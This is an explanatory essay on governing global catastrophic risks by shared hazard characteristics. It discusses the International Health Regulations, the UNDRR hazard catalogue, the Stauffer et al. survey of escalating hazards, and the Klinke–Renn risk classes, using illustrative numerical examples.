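# Governing Catastrophic Risks by Their Shared Characteristics

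## What it means to govern by characteristics

Most of the rules, plans and specialised agencies that governments and international bodies use to protect people deal with one danger each. For example, one treaty is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of observatories monitors volcanoes. Fewer apply to anything with certain properties, such as the ability to spread fast or persist in the environment, even if nobody had that particular thing in mind when writing the rule. The choice between the two approaches matters most for global catastrophes, because some possible causes may not exist yet.

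The rules for reporting disease outbreaks have moved from listing diseases to describing characteristics. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which countries warn one another of outbreaks. Until 2007, they required governments to report three diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO): cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the revised rules, governments must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria, according to WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*. The criteria are that the event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, and could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. An outbreak that is both serious and unusual must therefore be reported even if the disease has no name yet.

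The old rule is an example of hazard-specific governance, meaning rules, plans or institutions for one named hazard or a closed list of them. The new rule is mostly characteristic-based governance, meaning rules, plans or institutions that respond to a hazard's properties rather than its name. A hazard characteristic is a property that several hazards can share. The new rule is still hazard-specific for smallpox and three other named diseases, because a single case of any of them must be reported whatever the circumstances.

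### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Disaster researchers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which people ordinarily use to mean much the same thing. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the people, buildings, systems and other assets that a hazard can reach. Vulnerability is the conditions that make those people or systems more likely to suffer harm. UNDRR's official definition, *Disaster risk*, describes risk as the potential loss over a given period, expressed as a probability that depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, meaning the resources a society has for coping.

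A volcano on an empty island poses almost no risk to people. If settlers build a town at its foot, exposure rises, and if the houses have weak roofs, vulnerability rises too, even though the volcano itself hasn't changed.

Research on global catastrophes was slow to absorb this. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) points out that early work often treated risk as nearly the same thing as hazard, and so overlooked how the world would respond under stress. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and traces its shift from separate assessments of single large hazards towards the fuller breakdown of risk that disaster science uses.

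Speed of spread is a characteristic of the hazard, and the hazard is only one part of the risk. A virus that spreads quickly through a population without immunity may barely spread in a vaccinated one. "Escalation potential" therefore means a hazard's capacity to grow into a global or existential catastrophe, given matching exposures and vulnerabilities. Stauffer and colleagues think that hazards with this potential share characteristics that governments can use to prepare for hazards nobody has identified.

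A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that harms humanity on a global scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the population, or about 800 million people today. Stauffer and colleagues call that figure arbitrary and note that some researchers prefer 25% together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, so its death toll would have had to be roughly 40 to 130 times larger to reach even the 10% threshold.

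An existential risk is defined by an outcome that cannot be reversed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as given in *Existential Risk*, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An earlier grid by Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, classes the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable, and an existential risk as global and terminal. In a 2022 law quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, the United States Congress adopted a narrower definition that counts only human extinction.

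These definitions specify an event's outcome but not its cause. An asteroid, a virus or something nobody has thought of would qualify if it killed enough people. But the institutions that deal with such risks have mostly developed around individual causes.

### Why governance grows hazard by hazard

Institutions usually follow disasters. Between 1851 and 1900, states held ten conferences and negotiated eight conventions on the spread of infectious disease, according to *Global crises, global solutions* (2002). The convention they adopted in Venice in 1892 covered only cholera, so they had to adopt another in 1897 to cover plague.

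More recent reforms follow the same course. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) gives several examples. Humanitarian agencies reorganised how they coordinate relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. The Group of 20 began to hold meetings of heads of state and government during the financial crisis of 2008. WHO set up a health emergencies programme after Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014. Each reform strengthened the part of the system that had just come under strain. That is a sensible response to evidence, and it is also much easier to win money and votes for dealing with a danger that has recently killed people than for dealing with one that might do so in the future.

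Differences in expertise also lead to separate institutions. The people who can calculate an asteroid's orbit are not the people who can trace a virus, and each group builds its own institutions. Knowledge of these risks is therefore spread across government. The U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* requires a single assessment of them, and it directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate with sixteen listed sets of officials, including those responsible for nuclear security, geological surveys, space, public health and the Treasury.

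A rule that names a hazard also has the advantage of giving one office a clear duty, and outsiders can check whether it did its job. It is easier to establish whether a country has a case of cholera than whether an outbreak is "unusual", which officials can argue about for days. Britain built its emergency planning on this principle, with a "lead government department" for each kind of emergency. The weakness of this model became clear when COVID-19 outgrew the health department, which led the early response. The official inquiry into the pandemic later concluded that the model was "not appropriate" for emergencies that affect the whole of society, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

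*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) is the fullest survey of what a hazard-by-hazard system misses, though its mapping dates from 2019. It found that some hazards had no explicit international governance, including solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight. Other hazards were governed only in their milder forms. Climate agreements, for instance, concentrated on average outcomes and had no dedicated means of responding quickly to a looming tipping point. The survey also found no well-established arrangements for unknown risks, and no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them.

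Focusing on one hazard can even increase exposure to another. *Hazard*, a page on UNDRR's public information site PreventionWeb, gives the example of Aceh, Indonesia, where builders put some of the new housing in flood-prone areas after the 2004 tsunami.

Closed lists also go out of date. UNDRR and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, catalogued 302 hazards, and Stauffer and colleagues noticed that hazards related to artificial intelligence did not seem to be among them. Adding an entry is easy once someone notices the gap, but it is harder to deal with a hazard that emerges before it is listed.

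### Three kinds of unforeseen hazard

The United Nations' 2023 list of future shocks ends with a single line for "unforeseen risks". The phrase covers three quite different situations.

A known hazard can take a form or reach a scale that nobody planned for. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 just as Typhoon Yunya arrived. Rain soaked the ash as it piled up, and the heavy wet ash collapsed the roofs of homes and businesses. According to PreventionWeb, these collapses caused most of the 300 deaths directly associated with the eruption. Eruptions and typhoons were both familiar, but a plan that assumed dry ash would have underestimated the load on roofs.

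The virus that causes COVID-19 was new in 2019, but it belonged to a known class, the coronaviruses, one of which had already caused the international SARS outbreak of 2003. Britain had nonetheless planned for influenza. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the inquiry as saying that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a new kind of hazard. With them, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres put it, "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". A regulator of explosives in 1930 would have known about blast and fire, but had no reason to write rules about radioactive fallout, or about smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests on other continents. Jehn and colleagues count the danger of the first nuclear weapons among the things that made people realise humanity could go extinct.

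The borders between these depend on how broadly one defines the class. The 2019 coronavirus falls outside the class "influenza" but inside the class "viruses that spread through the air". With hindsight, one can always find a class broad enough to make a surprise look foreseeable, so the fair test is to use the class people were using beforehand. If a system copes well with a new coronavirus, that is some evidence of how it would handle other new viruses, but very little evidence of how it would handle a new kind of danger, as nuclear weapons were in 1945.

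### Anticipating and adapting

To anticipate is to act on a hazard before it has done serious harm. To adapt is to apply an existing rule or capacity to a hazard that has appeared, without first building a new institution. (Aid agencies use "anticipatory action" in a narrower sense, for decisions they take ahead of a humanitarian crisis, as in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*.)

Often governments do neither. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, WHO and the affected countries were slow to recognise the outbreak, and more than 11,000 people died. WHO set up a new institution, the emergencies programme, in 2016, but only after the harm was done. A flexible plan for one respiratory virus might have worked for another, and Britain had an influenza strategy from 2011 when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. But the government "neither applied it nor adapted it", according to the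 inquiry chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*.

A rule can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the other, depending largely on when anyone can observe the characteristic that triggers it. A laboratory can measure how long a chemical persists before a company sells it, so a rule about persistence lets officials anticipate harm. The death rate of a new disease becomes known only as people die. A rule triggered by the death rate can still help officials adapt, since it spares them months of negotiation over whether the disease is covered, but it cannot help them anticipate the harm. According to PreventionWeb, most warning systems have this limitation because they start up when an event crosses a preset threshold, and signals below the threshold lead to no action.

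### Missed dangers and false alarms

Setting such a threshold is an old problem in medical testing, and two measures from that field apply here. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

Suppose that 1,000 outbreaks occur in a year, and that 20 of them will become dangerous if nobody acts. One country reports only diseases on a fixed list. Its neighbour reports anything that meets general criteria. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

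| | Fixed list | General criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outbreaks reported, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 90% |
| Harmless outbreaks reported, of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Share of reports that are dangerous | 8 of 57 (14%) | 18 of 214 (8%) |

The general criteria pick up ten more dangerous outbreaks but also produce 147 more false alarms. Most reports are false alarms in both countries because dangerous outbreaks are rare. Fifteen false alarms for each extra outbreak found is a small burden if a report leads to a phone call and a laboratory test, but governments will soon stop reporting if it leads to a closed border. Officials can reduce false alarms by tightening the criteria, but they will then usually miss some real dangers.

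These figures are hard to obtain, and they can mislead for three reasons. First, a list that people drew up after a series of disasters will score perfectly on those disasters, but that score isn't evidence that it will identify the next one. Second, an outbreak that officials caught and stopped can later look like a false alarm. Third, for global catastrophes on the scale of the 10% threshold, modern institutions have no true cases to count, so the evidence has to come from smaller events, which may not behave in the same way.

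### How all-hazards planning differs

Characteristic-based governance starts from how a hazard behaves. All-hazards planning starts from what disasters do to people and what people then need, and it organizes emergency planning around tasks that most disasters require, such as warning, evacuation and medical care. The two are easy to confuse because both are meant to work without a list of named dangers.

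Very different hazards can have similar effects, and similar hazards can have different ones. A large asteroid, a super-volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have little in common as hazards. Astronomers may see an asteroid coming years ahead, and only nuclear war is a human decision. Yet Rhodes and Kemp point out that their severe effects would be very similar, since all could cool the planet and cut food production. One plan for feeding people through lost harvests would serve for all three. A respiratory virus and a self-copying computer worm both multiply by passing from one host to the next, so acting early and cutting connections helps against both. But they do different kinds of harm, so hospital beds would help only with the virus.

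Some proposals look like a mixture, such as the "Emergency Platform" that Guterres proposed in 2023. It is a set of protocols for bringing governments, UN agencies and others together in any type of global shock of sufficient scale, severity and reach. That trigger is general, but it depends on the damage and not on how the hazard works, so the proposal is closer to all-hazards planning. The difference matters in practice because planners can store food without knowing what will darken the sky, but a regulator who wants to stop a hazard before it does any damage needs to know something about the hazard itself.

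## The argument that new hazards will resemble old ones

People can write rules for a hazard nobody has imagined only if it has something in common with hazards they already know. Stauffer and colleagues argue in their 2023 briefing note for UNDRR that new hazards will, based on a survey of experts. If they are right, governments can partly prepare for dangers that don't exist yet.

### From 302 hazards to ten characteristics

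Stauffer and colleagues started from the catalogue of 302 hazards by UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC), which covers eight types of hazard very unevenly. It lists 88 biological hazards and 60 related to weather and water, but only eight societal hazards, which include armed conflict. Through expert groups linked to UNDRR, they surveyed specialists in all eight types about which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophic or existential risk, and how. They used 254 of the responses.

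Stauffer and colleagues chose among the hazards by measuring agreement, meaning the share of people with an opinion on a hazard who thought it could escalate. Agreement was 100% for international armed conflict (26 of 26 people) and 49% for flash floods (38 of 77). The researchers dropped every hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement.

The one geological hazard among the ten is volcanic gases and aerosols, which can block sunlight. The three biological hazards are deadly pandemics, harmful algal blooms, and antimicrobial resistance, the evolved ability of microbes to survive drugs. The four technological ones are nuclear weapons and the "nuclear winter" that might follow their use, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards related to the "Internet of things", the growing network of everyday devices connected to the internet. The last two are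 international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes. Respondents also named climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), which were not in the catalogue. Stauffer and colleagues added both as "drivers" that can create or worsen other hazards.

They inferred ten shared characteristics from these twelve. They matched each with a weakness in how governments and international bodies manage risk and a past event that exposed it.

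| Characteristic | Weakness in governance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth and self-propagation | Inadequate preparedness | West African Ebola outbreak, 2014–2016 |
| Global geographical scope | Limited geographical reach | COVID-19 pandemic |
| Severe, rapid, cascading impacts | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 |
| Irreversible shifts in society and the economy | Systemic rigidity | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
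| Bypassing of response and recovery capacity | Overwhelmed capacities | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Erosion of trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Poor management of uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Shared ownership between governments | Unclear shared responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Technological origins | Rules slower than technology | H5N1 bird flu research, 2011 |
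| Emerging and driven by development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 |

Some pairings are easy to follow. Governments tend to plan and release money in reaction to events, so they fall further behind a hazard that keeps doubling. In the bird flu case, two research groups independently made strains of H5N1 that spread more easily among mammals, and the main debate about how to oversee such work came afterward. Other pairings look more arbitrary. COVID-19 would illustrate poor preparedness just as well as Ebola does, and Chernobyl and Fukushima stand for different weaknesses even though both were nuclear accidents.

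Stauffer and colleagues argue that governments can adapt to new hazards by organising themselves around these characteristics, because even hazards that nobody can predict "will likely share the same characteristics". They also think that measures that work against one such hazard may work against others, and that studying escalation could reveal "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing.

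### What the survey can support

Agreement doesn't measure how dangerous or how likely a hazard is. A hazard assessed by five people scores 100% if all five say it can escalate, while one that 70 of 77 people say can escalate scores 91%. Five people answering by coin toss would all say yes about once in 32 tries, which is often enough to matter in a catalogue with hundreds of entries.

The resulting list is odd in places. It includes harmful algal blooms, although Stauffer and colleagues describe their effects as dead fish, poisonous shellfish and losses to fish farms. At worst, they expect "a major environmental crisis", which is far less severe than the death of 10% of humanity. The list also omits asteroids, even though the catalogue has an entry for near-Earth objects and asteroid impact is a standard example of a global catastrophic risk. Algal blooms may be on the list because the people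 who study them were the most likely to answer the question about them.

A larger problem is that the experts had almost no past catastrophes to observe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for UNDRR and the ISC by two of the 2023 note's authors, looks for past events that reached the 10% threshold and finds only the Black Death and a much-disputed collapse in human numbers that some researchers link to a prehistoric eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia. Even the highest estimate of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, 100 million, is only 5.4% of the world population at the time. The ten characteristics therefore mostly describe how experts expect a catastrophe to unfold.

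### The gaps in the catalogue

The original compilers deliberately left climate change out of the catalogue. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains that they included a hazard only if it could affect a community, had a measurable extent in space and time, and could be acted against both in advance and in response. They excluded underlying drivers of disaster, giving climate change as an example, though some of its effects, such as heatwaves and rising seas, have their own entries. AI was also missing, and Stauffer and colleagues could only suggest that it was too new or that it was really a collection of hazards.

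They hoped their findings would inform the next edition, which came out in June 2025. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part. They added hazards including space debris, tunnel failure and marine heatwaves. But the full list of 281 hazards in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) still has no entry for AI or for climate change as such.

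The new edition also has no entry for the Internet of things. Its editors replaced five entries on cyber hazards, including that one, with four about methods of attack, such as denial of service. So one of the ten hazards from which Stauffer and colleagues inferred their characteristics lost its separate entry within two years. This shows how much the results of such a survey depend on how editors divide hazards into entries, though it doesn't refute Stauffer and colleagues.

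The compilers' requirement that countermeasures be available is a problem for anyone worried about unforeseen hazards, because a new kind of hazard may have none at first. However, the new edition moves some way towards governing by characteristics, with "chapeau" profiles that each cover a whole class of hazards. The profile for toxic gases, for example, covers phosphine, which has no profile of its own. The one for persistent organic pollutants, a class of long-lasting toxic chemicals, covers members that nobody has recognised yet. These profiles are a sensible way to deal with new members of a known class, but they don't cover a hazard that belongs to no class on the list.

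### Characteristics that follow from the definition

Some of the ten characteristics were bound to turn up because they follow from how the hazards were defined and selected. Stauffer and colleagues define global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. They asked experts which hazards could lead to such a disaster, then reported that those hazards overwhelm established capacities. Global catastrophes are also global in scope by definition, and their definition of existential risk already includes the irreversible collapse of society.

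The inference that future hazards will share these characteristics is safe, but only because it is true by definition. It can't help anyone anticipate which new technology or virus will escalate, but it can help governments adapt. Any global catastrophe will cross borders and overwhelm national services, so agreements to share doctors, equipment and food between countries are worth having whatever the cause.

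To anticipate new hazards, officials need characteristics they can observe early, and only some of the ten qualify. A regulator knows from the start whether something is a technology and whether it is new. A laboratory can test whether a virus passes between animals or a program copies itself, and modellers can roughly estimate how far damage might spread. But officials can observe destroyed trust between governments or exhausted hospitals only after a hazard strikes. Uncertainty is visible early, but almost every new technology involves it, including the harmless ones.

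The characteristics are also less widely shared than the word "shared" suggests. A volcano doesn't multiply, has no technological origin and isn't new, but Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption large enough to cause a volcanic winter at one in six per century. They acknowledge that only some escalating hazards come from technology, and they illustrate each characteristic with one or a few hazards instead of checking all twelve against all ten. A rule for new technologies that copy themselves would cover an engineered virus but not a volcano.

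### The missing comparison

A characteristic shared by every escalating hazard would still be a poor warning sign if most other hazards had it too. Stauffer and colleagues did not check for this. They could have used the hazards with low agreement in their survey as a comparison group and counted how many of those grow exponentially, cross borders or come from technology.

Their own examples suggest that the overlap is large. They deliberately illustrated the ten weaknesses with hazards that had limited potential to escalate. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States and killed more than 1,200 people, and during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill it was unclear how large the spill was or how to stop it. Neither was close to a global catastrophe. If hurricanes and oil spills show the characteristics, the characteristics alone don't identify the hazards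 that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that inventors produce 1,000 new technologies, of which two will cause a catastrophe if nobody intervenes. Both dangerous ones have some characteristic, such as the ability to copy themselves, and so do 20% of the 998 harmless ones. A regulator who flags every technology with the characteristic will flag about 202, made up of the two dangerous ones and about 200 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged technology is catastrophic is then

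2 ÷ (2 + 0.20 × 998) ≈ 1%.

The test misses nothing, and yet 99 out of 100 flags are false alarms, simply because catastrophic technologies are so rare. It is still informative, since it raises the chance from 0.2% to 1%. How informative it is depends on how common the characteristic is among harmless technologies, which is what a comparison group would have measured:

| Share of harmless technologies with the characteristic | Harmless technologies flagged | Chance that a flagged technology is catastrophic |
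|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4% |
| 20% | 200 | 1% |
| 90% | 898 | 0.2% |

In the bottom row the regulator has learned practically nothing. "Technological origins" is worse still, because every item in this example has it.

Requiring several characteristics at once would reduce false alarms. If the regulator looks for three, each present in 20% of harmless technologies and independent of the others, only about eight harmless technologies will have all three, and the chance that a flagged technology is catastrophic rises to 20%. But the characteristics tend to occur together (something that multiplies quickly is also likely to cross borders), so the gain would be smaller. The regulator would also miss more dangerous technologies. If a dangerous technology has an 80% chance of having each characteristic, independently of the others, it will have all three only about half the time.

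As with outbreak reports, a low hit rate is acceptable if the response to a flag is cheap. Safety reviews of all 202 technologies, at $1 million each, would cost about $200 million, far less than a global catastrophe would. Banning all 202 would mean giving up some 200 harmless technologies, possibly including important medicines. So broad characteristics can justify a safety review, but stronger measures need more specific evidence.

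AI isn't an independent test of the inference, because Stauffer and colleagues included it among the twelve dangers from which they drew the characteristics. Nuclear weapons are a fairer test. A committee in 1930 that listed the shared characteristics of plague, influenza, great eruptions and world war might well have included wide geographical reach and ruined harvests, which also fit nuclear weapons. But if it had made contagion its main criterion, it would have missed them. The new hazard resembled the old ones more in its effects than in how it worked. This is a single case chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that the inference is more reliable for planning a response than for spotting a danger beforehand.

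### Common causes and common measures

Another argument for treating catastrophic risks together doesn't require the hazards to look alike. In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) points out that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather seem fundamentally different but "branch out from common drivers". He names geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement as those drivers. He also thinks governments face similar obstacles in dealing with each threat.

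Sepasspour, who has worked in the Australian prime minister's department, set out what governments could do about this in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a longer report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He proposes "overarching" policies that manage the whole set of risks, such as a joint risk assessment, common warning protocols and plans for recovery. He also proposes "cross-cutting" policies in fields that several catastrophic risks affect or depend on, including foreign policy, health, infrastructure and finance. A ministry planning a power grid, for example, would consider every catastrophe that could bring the grid down.

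This position is easier to defend. An unforeseen hazard could be unlike any before it and still come from an arms race, and a government that had calmed the arms race would have made the hazard less likely. Joint measures also save money, because one warning office costs less than five. But the drivers are broad. Economic growth and new technology produce vaccines as well as weapons, so a regulator who knows that a danger came from technological progress still doesn't know which technology to restrict. The approach is also still a proposal. GCRI describes the report as the first to apply an all-hazards framework to global catastrophic risk policy, and Sepasspour devotes much of her advice to asking researchers to study the idea and funders to pay for it.

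Joint policy would also help catch measures that reduce one risk but increase another. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives the example of AI-powered surveillance, which could help the authorities stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, and it could upset nuclear deterrence by exposing weapons that states rely on keeping hidden. An office responsible only for pandemics would have little reason to consider the other two effects.

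### The objection from vulnerability

Liu and colleagues disagree with hazard-centred thinking more generally. They treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and argue that an overwhelming hazard is sufficient but not necessary for humanity's ruin. Brittle technical systems, missing institutions and public distrust of the authorities could combine with lesser hazards to cause the same outcome more slowly. They call such outcomes "boring apocalypses", which a search for spectacular hazards would overlook.

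A numerical example illustrates the appeal of this. Suppose a country faces five hazards that contribute equally to its risk, but has noticed only four of them. If it halves one hazard, it removes a tenth of the total risk. If it could halve its vulnerability to all five, it would remove half the total risk, including half the risk from the unnoticed hazard, without having to guess what that hazard is.

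Liu and colleagues also worry that success against individual hazards could make things worse. Politicians can cite a simple technical fix, such as a programme to produce vaccines faster, as progress, and may then put off harder reforms. The public would feel safer even though most of the ways society could fail would remain.

Researchers who study systemic risk take a similar view on a larger scale. In the work that Sundaram and Mani review, much of the danger comes from connections within the world economy and its infrastructure, which can turn a local shock into a global one. Mani co-wrote one of the studies, on "pinch points" where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other vital links run close to volcanoes. A moderate eruption at one of these points could have worldwide effects, so the size of the eruption is a poor guide to the size of the disaster. A more familiar example is the container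 ship that ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021 and held up a large part of world trade for six days. No one screening hazards by their characteristics would have flagged a stranded ship, because it doesn't multiply and isn't a new technology.

This objection reveals a confusion in the list of ten. Several of the "hazard characteristics" partly describe the society that the hazard strikes, so a regulator can't measure them by examining a virus or a computer program. For example, whether a disease overwhelms the hospitals depends on the number of beds and nurses as well as on the disease, and trust between governments can be weak before any hazard arrives.

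The best reply is that vulnerability depends on the hazard. People are vulnerable to a new virus because they lack immunity and to volcanic ash because their roofs are weak, and stronger roofs won't help against the virus. A government that wants to make its people less vulnerable to an unknown hazard still has to assume some of the hazard's characteristics, for example that it will spread from person to person or cut off the power. The objection does hold for a few improvements, such as spare capacity and officials the public trusts, which help in many kinds of disaster.

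Some hazards are also too severe for resilience to be enough. Liu and colleagues concede that direct technological solutions "may certainly be indispensable" against some existential risks. Better hospitals would reduce the deaths from an escaped strain of H5N1, but a government deciding whether to let a laboratory create such a strain needs to know how easily it would spread.

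## Sorting hazards into classes

A regulator who has measured how easily a virus spreads still has to decide what to do about it. One way to decide is to score hazards on several properties, group those with similar scores and choose a strategy for each group. This kind of classification focuses on how hazards differ, whereas Stauffer and colleagues listed what escalating hazards have in common.

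### Profiles of dangerous technologies

Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983), in *The nature of technological hazard*, expressed the physical, biological and social properties of technologies as numbers and built a profile of each technology, which they called its "hazardousness". A profile contains more information than an estimate of expected deaths. A technology that kills one person every day has the same average death toll as one that kills nobody for 1,000 days and then 1,000 people at once, but only the second could overwhelm a city's hospitals. In pilot experiments, people understood the profiles, which seemed to capture much of what worries the public about technology. Hohenemser and colleagues suggested that governments could use the profiles to decide which hazards to deal with first.

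In *Managing Technological Hazards*, Kates lists five features of extremely hazardous technologies that the group came to recognise. Some technologies, such as pesticides, are designed to be poisonous. Some materials, such as asbestos, stay potent for a long time and do harm only after a long delay. Jumbo jets can cause a catastrophe in a single accident, while motor vehicles do harm persistently and almost everywhere. The fifth feature is the capacity to cause global damage that nobody has yet quantified. Kates's example is acid rain, an odd choice because it is mostly a regional problem.

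None of these features makes a technology surprising. Pesticides are designed to kill, and everyone knows that cars crash. Kates remarks that "high hazardousness is not necessarily surprising" and looks for the source of surprise in other properties. He takes two of them from the sociologist Charles Perrow. The parts of a complex technology can interact in ways that its operators did not foresee. If a technology is tightly coupled, the failure of one component starts a process that nobody can stop. Perrow regarded a technology as high-hazard if it combined both properties with the potential for catastrophe. Kates also mentions living things that respond to a technology. Insects, for example, can evolve resistance to a pesticide, which may surprise the farmers who rely on it even though its toxicity was predictable.

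An engineer can often judge a system's complexity and coupling from its design, before any accident, which makes these traits useful to anyone worried about unforeseen hazards. But it matters who does the judging. Kates thought society's best protection against technological surprise was scientists who know a technology well but have no part in developing or producing it.

### Six classes and three strategies

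In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) attached a management strategy to each of their classes. They had developed the scheme for the German government's advisory council on global environmental change, of which Renn was a member. The council used it to classify 21 global risks and sent the results to the environment and research ministries.

They score a hazard on eight criteria. The first two are the probability of damage and its extent, and the third is "incertitude", the remaining uncertainty in those two estimates. The next four are how widely the damage spreads, how long it persists, whether it can be reversed, and how long it takes to appear. The last is the "potential of mobilization", meaning the conflict and alarm that a hazard provokes when people feel it violates their interests or values.

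A hazard that scores low on every criterion is in the "normal area", where officials can simply weigh risks against benefits. In the "intolerable area" at the other end, they should ban or replace whatever causes the hazard. Most of the scheme concerns the hazards in between. Even if each of the eight criteria could only be low, high or uncertain, there would be 6,561 combinations. Klinke and Renn reduced these to six classes by grouping hazards that are extreme in similar ways, and named the classes after figures from Greek mythology.

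| Class | Probability | Damage | Other deciding property | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | None | Nuclear power plants, dams, meteorites | Science-based |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquakes, AIDS, nuclear early warning systems | Science-based |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | Sudden climate shifts, "mad cow disease" (BSE) | Precautionary |
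| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Persistence | Persistent organic pollutants | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

The science-based strategies are for hazards whose possible damage experts can estimate. A Damocles hazard, such as a dam, first calls for reducing its potential for disaster through technical changes or a safer substitute. For a Cyclops hazard, the first task is to find out how probable a disaster is. In the meantime, strict liability and compulsory insurance give whoever creates the risk a reason to reduce it.

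The precautionary strategies apply when neither the probability nor the damage is clear. Officials should restrict where and when people use a Pythia technology while researchers learn more about it. For a Pandora hazard, officials should first look for substitutes and then limit or ban it, because the damage may be irreversible.

"Discursive" strategies use public discussion to make people take Cassandra hazards more seriously and fear Medusa hazards less. Cassandra hazards, named after the prophet whose true warnings were ignored, do their damage so far in the future that governments put off dealing with them. Experts think Medusa hazards frighten people more than the evidence justifies, so officials should build trust through independent sources of information and by involving the public in decisions.

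Emergency preparation comes third on the list for every class except Medusa, and the measures are nearly the same for each of those classes. The class mainly determines what officials should do before an emergency.

### How a substance changes class

Klinke and Renn illustrate the process with a hypothetical substance. Companies use it in many countries, it is highly persistent, and there are reasonable grounds to think its effects are irreversible. Nobody yet knows how likely or how large the damage would be. The substance therefore starts in the Pandora class, and officials should restrict it and pay for research.

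If the research confirms fears that the substance is persistent or its harm irreversible, the substance becomes intolerable and officials should urgently replace or ban it. But if the harm appears so long after exposure that a ban would achieve little, the substance moves towards the Cassandra class. The task is then to persuade the main companies and governments to take responsibility for the long term.

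The substance could also take a longer route. Suppose officials stop it from spreading everywhere. It then leaves the Pandora class, but its probability and damage are still uncertain, so it becomes a Pythia hazard. Researchers then establish that the damage would be large, which moves it to the Cyclops class, and go on to estimate the probability. If the probability is low, the substance joins the Damocles class, and officials try to reduce the possible damage to a normal level. If they fail, they have to decide whether its benefits justify keeping it. If the probability is high, the substance joins the Cassandra class when the harm is delayed, and officials ban it when the harm is not delayed.

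Even when experts judge that a substance has become safe, it may pass through the Medusa class if the public doesn't believe them. Klinke and Renn compare this with the uproar in Germany over nuclear waste transports, which they considered a low risk to health.

Officials make most of these moves because they have learned something, not because the substance has changed. A class therefore partly describes what people know at the time. This helps with a new hazard, since officials can place it before they have complete data and move it as they learn more.

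### Hazards that are hard to place

The advantage disappears if nobody suspects a problem, because officials will record a technology's damage as "uncertain" only if they have some reason for doubt. Asbestos was widely used before people realised it harmed health. A panel that scored it early on would probably have recorded a low probability, little damage and no delay, and so placed it in the normal area. Delay is harder to assess than persistence because nobody can observe it until the harm appears.

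Officials could instead treat every new technology as uncertain until someone shows otherwise, but the Pythia class would then fill up with false alarms.

The Medusa class has the opposite problem. It covers hazards that the public fears and experts consider minor, but a serious hazard that experts have underestimated would also fit that description. Officials who put such a hazard in this class would start by building public confidence when they should be checking whether the public is right. Klinke and Renn list further research among the measures for this class, but only second.

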